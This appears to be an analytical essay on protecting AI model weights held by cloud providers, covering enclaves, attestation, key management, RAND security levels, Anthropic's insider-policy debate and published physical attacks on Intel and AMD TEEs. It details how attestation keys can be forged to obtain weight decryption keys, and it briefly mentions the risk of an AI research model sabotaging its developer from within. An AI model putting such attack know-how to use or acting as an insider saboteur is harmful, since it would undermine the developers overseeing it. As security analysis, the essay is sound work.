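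The enclave's signed attestation covers the boot process, the operating system and the program. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in the attestation. If the attestation passes the KMS's checks, the KMS encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the provider's programs cannot read the message they relay. The enclave recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and starts answering queries.

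The temporary keys prevent a dishonest host from starting a genuine enclave, forwarding its attestation to the KMS, and keeping the decryption key the KMS returns.

The program inside the enclave is not secret, and it must not contain any secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. It is a general loader that can run many models, so the developer may rarely need to change it. That helps, because each change means another hash for the KMS to accept.

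Old versions of the loader are a particular danger. If the developer replaces a flawed loader but the KMS still accepts the old hash, an attacker can start the flawed version, pass the attestation check, and use the flaw to run other code beside the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The developer has to withdraw approval from every retired version, and also has to make sure that the KMS never releases a key to an enclave in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program run.

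If all of this works, a team that opens the server at an executive's request will find encrypted data in its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the remaining risks, and researchers have demonstrated some against TEEs in the laboratory. The design therefore makes Habryka's attack much harder only to the extent that the chip can withstand tampering by someone with physical access to it.

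### Where the developer keeps the key

The enclave protects the weights only if nobody can get the key another way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS, and each leaves the developer trusting someone or something different.

| Where the KMS runs | Main advantage | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own KMS, in the developer's cloud account | Convenient, and may already know how to check the provider's enclaves | The provider, and everyone who can edit the key's access policy |
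| A machine the developer owns, outside the provider's control | The provider's staff cannot edit the policy | The developer's own engineering and staff, and the connection between the two sites |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected hardware | The enclave's hardware and code |

If the developer uses the provider's own KMS, the executive does not need to open a server, because staff could copy the encrypted file from storage and have the KMS decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that the provider essentially has access to such a KMS, both in the data centre and over the network, and could bypass its policies. Even a perfect TEE would not prevent this attack, which does not involve the TEE. Any KMS that is run by another party and protected only by software rules has the same weakness. A developer that uses the provider's KMS therefore has no zero-trust relationship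 with the provider, even if every chip in the data centre encrypts its memory.

Moving the KMS to the developer's own machine takes that power away from the provider. The developer then has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake there could let a malicious enclave pass as genuine. The developer's administrators also become more dangerous, since they now control the key. But the provider's executive has no authority over them, so the controls on them don't fail when the provider's controls do.

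Keeping the KMS inside the enclave leaves the fewest people to trust, but it is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose everything when they stop. One workaround is to keep an enclave running at all times and hold the key in its encrypted memory. An attacker who breaks the enclave would then get the key too, but the extra loss is small because they could already read the decrypted weights.

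Wherever the KMS runs, the developer can log every decryption and investigate any it didn't expect. For a particularly dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server must load the weights. A server needs the key only when it starts, so this might not disrupt the service much, and it would give a thief few chances to request the key.

Anthropic was also exploring having other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. This could guard against a dishonest developer as well as a dishonest provider, and would give outsiders some evidence of what code handles the key.

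### Getting the weights to the accelerators

An enclave on the main processor is not enough, because accelerators do most of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring accelerators inside the protected area.

Some accelerators have their own TEE. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in private memory, and disable the debugging features that could expose that memory. In the simplest design, only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor forwards data it cannot read, so it needs no protection of its own. In another design, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator, and sends them through a shared encrypted buffer. This design depends on two TEEs, so a flaw in either could expose the weights.

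If the accelerator has no TEE, engineers can reserve it for the enclave on the processor by setting up the hardware so that only the enclave's processor cores can reach it. They can also treat the entire virtual machine as the enclave, which is simpler but brings a whole operating system and its possible flaws inside the protected area. These measures keep other software away from the accelerator but don't encrypt the data sent to it, so they are weak against Habryka's team, which is in the building and can attach equipment to the wiring.

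In June 2025, Anthropic was working on a system that put a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine. To the rest of the inference server, the loader looked like an accelerator. It accepted only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signed code that several engineers had reviewed. Most of the inference software could then change often without putting the weights at risk. Anthropic also raised the possibility of limiting outgoing data at the loader. This would be more useful against the provider than a cap in the provider's network, which the network's administrators may be able to raise. But the loader relied for its isolation on the hypervisor, which the provider writes.

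Pattern Labs and Anthropic treated the accelerator as a single device connected to a host, and left the security of the links between accelerators outside their paper's scope. A two-terabyte model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so a developer has to divide it among several, which constantly exchange data over fast connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. Those connections carry the model's intermediate results and may also carry weights, depending on how the developer loads and divides the model. A developer could follow the June 2025 design exactly and still leave this traffic open to a probe.

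### Why outsiders must be able to check the enclave's code

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. If a provider builds the loader and adds a hidden function that copies out the weights, the hardware will still attest to that version. The developer therefore has to know what the code behind the approved hash does.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the provider own the source code jointly, or publish it so that customers can inspect it too. But the machine runs the compiled program, which someone may have altered during compilation. A reproducible build would reveal such a change. One party compiles the source and publishes the result, and the others compile the same source and confirm that they get an identical file. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging that turns the program into an enclave image. Where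 that is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can adopt an image that an outside group has built and checked.

The build computer is an obvious target because code inserted there becomes part of the approved version. Outside tools are also a risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed a set of enclave-building tools being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs.

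Hardware isolation still depends on people to review the code carefully, protect the build server and keep the list of approved versions up to date. But it moves many of the important organisational controls from the provider to the developer, where the provider's executives cannot overrule them. This separation is weaker when the provider also designs the accelerator, as Amazon and Google do, because the engineers who build its security features work for the same executives.

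### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 report specifies this kind of isolation at its two highest security levels. At SL4, RAND calls for a physically protected TEE with a key that never leaves it. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have examined in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

RAND noted that confidential computing on the GPUs then on the market lacked the necessary physical protection and might not be ready for commercial use, so it required the technology only "when available". It still included the measure because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. The condition on keys is also demanding, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as effectively requiring a KMS inside the enclave, which rules out more convenient arrangements.

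RAND expected guards to be needed alongside hardware protection. At SL4, no one person or pair of people should be able to reach the protected machines without further approval. Staff may not bring phones or laptops near the machines, and hardware must prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. Employees should know whom to tell about suspected theft, including the FBI if a senior official is involved. RAND wrote this reporting rule for AI developers, but a cloud provider could adopt it too, which would partly address the risk of a dishonest executive. RAND also asks for the most advanced grade of zero-trust architecture on the developer's network, in addition to the hardware protection behind a zero-trust relationship.

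Some of these requirements would be very hard to meet in a rented commercial data centre. The developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not provide enough isolation, though a more specialised service might. RAND also wants hardware to limit the total data leaving each protected setup, and suggests a cap of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, the entire setup could produce about 400 tokens a second, enough for ten users at 40 tokens a second each. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were practical.

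SL5 goes further. One of its two storage options is a sealed device, similar to a hardware security module, that would hold the weights themselves. The device could answer queries and carry out limited fine-tuning but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device, and wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Kasten could point to SL3, a lower level of the same scale, which does not require confidential computing. RAND says SL3 should withstand insiders and industrial espionage organisations, which would suggest that layered controls are enough against a corporate espionage team. However, SL3 assumes that the weights sit on machines the developer does not share with other organisations, in a cloud network for sensitive data such as Amazon's GovCloud, with no third-party service able to access them. A team working for the provider may have the skills of an SL3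 attacker, but it starts with much of the access that SL3 is meant to deny.

RAND also warned that investing more against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defending against another, and gave physical access as an example. The warning supports Habryka's position against anyone who proposes egress limits and code review as a substitute for protection against a probe. It doesn't rule out guarding the room better, since that addresses the same attack.

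### Was Anthropic asking for something it didn't have?

Habryka wrote that most of what the June 2025 paper described was not standard practice in data centres. The paper's framing and timing suggested to him that the data centres Anthropic used did not fully comply with it.

The paper alone is weak support for this. It sets out general principles and does not list what Anthropic's providers lacked. It even says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had products that provided some of the necessary guarantees. A company might publish such a design because it wants the protection, is halfway to building it, or has finished.

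The announcement that accompanied the paper is much better evidence. Anthropic wrote there that it was still early in the work and could not yet forecast specific designs. It noted that some accelerators did not fully support confidential computing and urged chip designers to add that support. The strongest evidence is its statement that it relies on providers for physical security, because that is what Habryka's executive would subvert.

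Habryka published his post five months later, and the position could have changed by then. Anthropic's Jason Clinton commented that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether he was confident that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Habryka says Clinton replied briefly that a policy update in May had already excluded sophisticated insiders, and added some remarks off the record. This answer suggests that the isolation was incomplete, since a company whose hardware prevented such extraction could have said yes. It doesn't prove it, because security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences to strangers.

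"Incomplete" protections could still range from weak to strong. In June 2025, Anthropic said that widely supported methods could already disable debugging features and prove which code a server was running. If those methods were in place, they would have made theft harder for a remote administrator but done much less to stop someone with physical access to an open server. Habryka's inference is therefore sound for the attack he described, but it is little evidence of how exposed the weights were to everyone else at the provider.

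### What exists in 2026

The hardware has improved since then. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia announced confidential computing for an entire rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which partners were due to offer in the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). An undated Nvidia product page describes the rack as in full production. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the NVLink connections between GPUs, and called it the first platform to do this across a whole rack.

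This addresses what the June 2025 paper left out. Earlier Nvidia chips could run a TEE, but a model spread over many GPUs also needs protection for the traffic between them. If the new rack performs as reported, a developer could keep a model with trillions of parameters inside one protected area. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says this causes almost no slowdown and that customers can move any model into an enclave without changing its code. Both are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither concerns how well the rack resists physical attack.

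VentureBeat argued that customers would be able to verify their cloud provider's security cryptographically instead of having to trust a contract. That will be true only if the provider installs the racks and offers them with the protections switched on, and the developer checks the attestation and keeps the key out of the provider's hands. A developer that runs its weights on the new hardware but leaves the key in the provider's KMS will still rely on the provider's staff.

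Services for hosting models confidentially also exist. By mid-2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold confidential computing products. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cited both Amazon's sample code for running a language model in one of its enclaves and an exploratory project on Nvidia's H100. Amazon also designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access to customers' data, and put that guarantee in its terms of service. These examples show that the method works in practice, but running a sample model in an enclave is much less demanding than serving a frontier model to millions of people.

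Anthropic faces a further difficulty because it uses several kinds of chip. The commentator elsiejang1 wrote that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If that is still true, moving every copy of the weights on Nvidia hardware into a protected rack would not protect the copies on TPUs.

Clinton has since publicly advocated confidential computing. In the abstract of his keynote at the June 2026 Confidential Computing Summit, Clinton (2026) predicted that AI models would soon find security bugs before software shipped, giving defenders a permanent advantage. He added that a leak of those models' weights would give attackers the advantage overnight, and he described confidential computing as "the control that protects the control." According to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), he told the audience that frontier model developers need TEEs and hardware-based assurances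 to deploy safely across many different data centres.

That is close to Habryka's view of what the weights require, and it comes from the person who had answered him seven months earlier. But there is no claim in the abstract or in Converge Digest's report that Claude's weights already run this way. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report kept sophisticated insiders out of scope, which suggests that any such protection was still incomplete.

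## The case that cloud executives are not the threat to plan for

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave Habryka a different answer from Kasten's. He argued that Anthropic did not yet need to stop a cloud executive who ordered a theft, because such a theft was unlikely and would add little to the dangers that concerned him. He did not argue that organisational controls would stop the executive. If he is right, then against this attacker the developer needs neither a zero-trust relationship, in which hardware keeps the weights unreadable to the provider's staff, nor a compensating control.

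### Who would be dangerous with a stolen model

Karnofsky began with what a thief might do with the weights. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one trigger for ASL-3 security was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model would most help people who want a weapon but lack the expertise. In the discussion under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Karnofsky wrote that his concern at this capability level was mainly individual terrorists or small groups, and that security which keeps out most opportunistic attackers would contain it. Amazon has no interest in making a biological weapon, so if it stole the weights, this risk would rise only if they then spread beyond the company.

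He also did not believe the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval, and he thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He saw limited benefit in extra protection against people with authorised access, because they are hard to guard against and their employer has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them well.

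Karnofsky qualified the first two points. He allowed that theft by a provider could add appreciably to the risk at higher capability levels, so his argument needs to be checked again as models improve.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In it, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote to "internal employees" then split insiders into two groups:

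- A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against this person.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic put this person out of scope, along with insiders working for a state.

The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argued that the weapons threat required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals) was a likelier route to that than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who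 could steal the model did not significantly affect the risk.

Jason Clinton's statement that cloud deployments get the same ASL-3 protections as any other is consistent with this exclusion, because a developer can apply one standard to every deployment without that standard covering this attacker. Karnofsky said that his point about scope was separate from Clinton's about security levels at the cloud partners. Neither man claimed a zero-trust relationship, and version 2.2 did not promise one. It mentions zero trust only in the older ASL-2 standard, which refers to zero-trust architecture as a way to admit only approved devices to the network.

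Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka considered whether the cloud companies belonged among these groups and rejected the idea. An executive who can have a server opened doesn't need an unknown flaw. And if Amazon and Google are capable enough to qualify, it is hard to limit the list to about ten.

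### Whether a provider's employee is an "insider"

The exclusion covers Habryka's executive only if someone who works for Amazon can be an insider at Anthropic. Habryka thought this stretched the meaning of "insider" too far. The wording of version 2.2 mostly supports him. The footnote depends on the phrase "internal employees", and the changelog's reason mentions only employees. In the ASL-2 standard, Anthropic covered suppliers under a separate heading from its insider risk programme, which it put under "Workforce".

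Karnofsky replied that he had searched for "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed closer to his reading. Security specialists do often define insiders by access rather than employer, which makes sense because a contractor with a password poses much the same problem as an employee with one. Another participant searched RAND's report on weight security and found that its discussions of insiders almost always mentioned employees, though one passage gave them only as an example.

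Habryka said he had discussed the policy with 5 to 15 people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and that nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky was unconvinced, though not confident either. Habryka's informal poll shows that the wording misled some careful readers, but he chose whom to ask. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would also settle any unintentional ambiguity, rather than neutral readers. Anthropic would then try to clarify the text in the next update.

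The two men also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that the broad reading counted 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while he and the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that more of the people who met the definition would be inside Anthropic than outside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Neither published a count. If 50 to 100 is about right for Anthropic's own staff, Karnofsky's answer implies a total below 200.

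Both could be right, because they were counting different people. Habryka counted everyone who could reach a machine that processes the weights, which is the group the footnote describes. Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights themselves. When Habryka pressed him, Karnofsky confirmed that he meant this second group, and said that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

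| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Provider's technician | Provider's administrator | Provider's executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka's reading) | In scope as part of an espionage team | In scope as part of an espionage team | In scope as part of an espionage team |
| Anyone who can get access to systems that process weights (the footnote's wording, extended to providers) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope if able to request access |
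| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | In scope | In scope unless authorised | In scope unless authorised |

Karnofsky's clarification kept the number small but weakened the exclusion. Habryka pointed out that an executive without authorised access to the weights was back in scope, and that Anthropic would be breaking its policy if that executive could take them. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, including partner employees with physical access to the machines. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. By then he was also relying on the controls working, which is Kasten's position and needs the same evidence.

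The policy would still exclude executives who do have authorised access from the threats it covers. Habryka asked whether Anthropic could therefore send its weights to the head of a rival company, on a promise not to use them, without breaching the policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would not stop counting a theft as a security incident just because the attacker was out of scope. That is a fair answer about how Anthropic would react afterwards, but the policy still did not require it to protect against such a theft beforehand. Habryka did not know whom Anthropic had authorised, but he thought the gap might leave hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and the motive to steal the weights.

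### How likely an attempt is

Habryka's figure of about 6% for an attempt by one of the three companies within a year is a personal guess, and he showed no calculation. The figure includes failed attempts, and it covers any competitor's weights, so the chance for Anthropic alone should be somewhat lower.

He compared a theft of weights to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker installed software that cheated pollution tests. He thought a theft would be a scandal of roughly that size, very big but not unprecedented. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can organise serious wrongdoing among many employees and hide it for years. We can't tell from it how often companies do this, and most of the firms that could have cheated in a comparable way may never have tried.

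Karnofsky gave no number, but he may not have been far from Habryka, who also called the scenario not particularly likely. An event with a 6% chance usually doesn't happen. But if the risk stayed at 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 17% over three years and 27% over five. Whether a developer can accept that risk depends almost entirely on how much harm the theft would do. For a model whose main danger is helping amateurs build weapons, Karnofsky had good reason to think a copy inside Google would do little harm.

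### Greenblatt's objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the exclusion in May 2025, six months before Habryka's post. He was writing about Anthropic's own employees, but most of his objections also apply to the provider's staff.

He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that weapons risk alone did not call for very strong security. But he noted that people might steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and the copy could then spread widely. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because someone other than the first thief could do the damage. A provider that took the weights for its own research would have good reason to keep them to itself, but someone else could steal its copy, which would be outside Anthropic's protection.

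Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude insiders from scope and still protect itself against organised cybercriminals, whom it had included. Such groups typically break into employees' accounts and use their access. A criminal may be able to steal even a loyal Amazon administrator's password. Controls that cannot stop the administrator may not stop the criminal either, although device and location checks can sometimes distinguish the two.

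Greenblatt's most important objection concerned AI research. Version 2.2 also required ASL-3 security for a model that could fully do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from such a model was generally sabotage from within the company, which does not depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that the model could also seriously speed up AI development for anyone who had a copy, and that risk might rise a great deal if a hostile or less careful developer got one. ASL-3 security also had to be enough until a model reached the next threshold, which he guessed might not happen until AI was speeding up research about fivefold. He argued that the stricter ASL-4 standard should apply earlier.

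If Greenblatt is right, terrorists are the wrong attackers to plan around. A small group would have little use for a stolen research model, because AI research takes enormous numbers of accelerators, which cloud companies own.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky led the work, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as a commitment, but moved security at RAND's SL4, which should withstand leading state-sponsored groups, into its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that a developer that held itself to such standards alone could fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite fairly favourably, partly because they preferred candour about constraints to promises a company would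 not keep, but they considered the weaker security commitment a real change.

Habryka had suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers or, failing that, replacing the word "insider" or at least defining it. Karnofsky had said he would push for clarification, but he had also concluded that including so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake. That conclusion seems to have had more influence. By version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the body of the policy no longer distinguished between basic and sophisticated insiders. It gave no new definition, and one passage now counted AI systems as "insiders".

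Version 3.4 instead has a general rule for which attackers matter. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. It also recommends safeguards against malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, and controls that bind the developer's employees and contractors, including its chief executive.

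thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the attention to insiders in the first version of the rewrite, while insisting that nothing in it was a commitment. The part about the chief executive is also narrower than it first appears. It concerns people who evade the company's rules on how they may use its models, and it does not mention the executives of a cloud provider. Anthropic does commit to meeting its recommendations, or to matching its rivals' precautions, in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor. Otherwise it may fall short of them without breaking its policy.

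### Whether the original reasoning survives 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers were still in control of the work.

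Greenblatt had this kind of capability in mind, and it may have come sooner than he expected. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026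 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

So the findings do not show that a copy stolen in 2026 would have led to catastrophe, but they do undermine Karnofsky's reason for discounting the theft, which was that the danger came from terrorists. His argument was about the models of 2025, and he had said it might not hold for stronger ones. The old policy, version 2.2, had a similar threshold of two years of AI progress in one. A model that reached it would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to protect against theft by state-level adversaries. States recruit and coerce insiders, so such a standard could hardly avoid covering at least some of the people with access at a cloud provider. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold leads to a recommendation for security roughly at SL4 and a commitment to pursue a list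 of projects, including research into much stronger security.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in releases keeps customers from misusing a new model, but does not by itself make the weights harder to steal. It may make them more attractive to steal, because a rival can pay to use the best model while it is on sale but would have to take a copy of an unreleased one.

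### A provider that is also a competitor

Google has the clearest motive, because it rents machines to Anthropic and develops rival models through Google DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft build models too. A company in this position could study stolen weights for clues to how Anthropic designed and trained the model, or run the model privately to speed up its own research. Private use would be harder to detect than selling the stolen model publicly, although the company would have to hide the theft from its own researchers or trust them to keep it secret. Habryka mentioned that theft by a competitor had come up in at least one scenario exercise he took part in, set not far beyond the capability thresholds of the time.

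Anthropic evidently thinks that helping rivals go faster is harmful, or at least undesirable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported a similar explanation from the co-founder Sam McCandlish, who called the information commercially sensitive and feared giving others a road map. If a description of the methods is too valuable to let rivals read, a working copy of the model that does the research is surely worth protecting from them too.

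Cloud providers still have strong reasons not to steal model weights. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so stealing its weights would damage their own asset, and a discovered theft would put their much larger cloud businesses at risk. These reasons probably explain why even Habryka's estimate was low. They weaken as the weights become more valuable, and he made his estimate a year before METR reported that AI was driving most of Anthropic's acceleration.

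Anthropic's own rule in version 3.4 also supports planning for this attacker. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but it can withdraw that support at any time. Google falls outside the exemption for companies that need not treat each other as threats unless a credible body can hold it to common safety rules. Karnofsky could still answer that a theft by Google is not plausible enough to plan for. That would now be a judgement about Google's intentions, because the argument that such a theft would do little harm is weaker than it was in 2025.

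## Does hardware isolation hold against someone with physical access?

A developer that plans for a hostile provider will want a zero-trust relationship, in which hardware keeps the weights unreadable to the provider's staff. Whether that protects against Habryka's executive depends on how well the hardware resists someone who opens the server. In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD server processors. One team spent less than 50 euros on equipment and another less than $1,000. Both companies replied that they don't promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind. A developer with hardware isolation therefore still needs physical security, and has to decide who should provide it.

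### What the researchers recovered

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's processor and its main memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to that memory to hide it from anyone watching the wiring, but current server TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, identifies this repetition as a major cause of two of the three attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

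WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It targeted SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledged that an attacker could use the method to obtain the keys that sign SGX attestations.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and British universities, both observes and interferes with memory traffic. According to Intel, it lets an attacker freely read and change SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven reported that the attack uses a board costing under 50 euros and works on both Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek noted that the same group had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment. The chip makers responded to the earlier attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

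TEE.fail matters most for model weights because it works on DDR5, the newer memory standard, and on TDX and SEV-SNP, the Intel and AMD technologies that protect whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted Intel's attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from attackers.

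With the Intel key, the team could sign false attestations. They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work with no TEE protection. This did not require breaking into an Nvidia chip.

Some attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Milan is an older generation, but the result matters because the platform engineer and the administrator may have deep access to a server's software without ever entering the building.

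| Attack | Processors and TEEs | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) | Server's memory hardware | No figure from Intel | A way to reach SGX attestation keys | No effect reported |
| Battering RAM | Intel (SGX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) | Server's motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | No effect reported |
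| TEE.fail | Intel (SGX, TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP), with DDR5 | Memory hardware and the host's operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, signing keys on AMD | Bypassed |
| EPYC Milan attack | AMD EPYC Milan (SEV-SNP) | Software only | None | Root secret behind attestation | No effect reported |

These results concern Intel and AMD processors and, indirectly, the Nvidia GPUs attached to them. They are not direct evidence about Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs, which Anthropic also uses. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack uses Nvidia's own processors, so it would need separate tests.

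### Why a forged attestation is worse than one compromised server

An interposer on one server exposes the secrets that pass through that server. A stolen attestation key does more damage because an attacker can use it to pass off another machine as a genuine enclave running the approved loader. The developer's key management service (KMS) then sends that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

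Someone who can forge that proof can make an ordinary computer look like such an enclave. The KMS finds a valid signature and a matching code fingerprint, so it releases the key. The thief also needs the encrypted weights file, but many people at a provider may be able to copy that from storage.

Suppose a developer runs its model on 5,000 servers and its KMS accepts any genuine Intel chip. A thief can buy a second-hand server with a suitable chip, work on it at home for months to extract its attestation key, and use the key to impersonate another of the developer's servers. Guards and cameras around the real servers won't detect this because the thief never goes near them. The KMS will log the request, but the entry may look like a normal server starting up. The thief can use the same key to get the next model too, until someone discovers the theft and the developer or Intel stops accepting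 that chip.

The enclave's temporary encryption keys don't prevent this, because here the thief creates them and has the private half.

If a KMS released the key only to an accelerator, based on the accelerator's own attestation, forging the processor's attestation should not be enough to get the key. But confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires a processor with Intel's or AMD's protection, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Software in the protected virtual machine on that processor also sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. If the processor's protection fails, an attacker may be able to read the weights on their way to the GPU, even if the GPU's own protection holds.

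### The weights inside the GPU

During inference, the weights are in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, where an interposer in the server's main memory can't read them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of models from servers, a GPU in confidential mode controls which programs may read this memory but doesn't encrypt the weights stored there. Encrypting it would slow the GPU down too much, because the GPU reads the weights every time it processes a query.

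This is less alarming than it sounds because the memory chips sit inside the same sealed package as the GPU, with no removable module and no slot where a technician could insert a board. An attacker would have to open the package without destroying it or get past the GPU's access controls, and neither method resembles the attacks of 2025.

Nvidia has protected the more accessible routes to data on its GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for everything that enters or leaves the GPU over PCIe, the connection to the processor. The same data is encrypted differently in each message, so the connection lacks the weakness that the researchers exploited in main memory. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables a hardware debugging port and blocks the server's maintenance controller from reaching customer data. The Hopper generation sends data between the eight GPUs in a server unencrypted,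 while the Blackwell generation encrypts it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and hard for outsiders to inspect. The researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia. The Intel and AMD designs have also been studied for much longer, so the lack of a cheap published attack on the GPU package itself is only moderate evidence of its strength.

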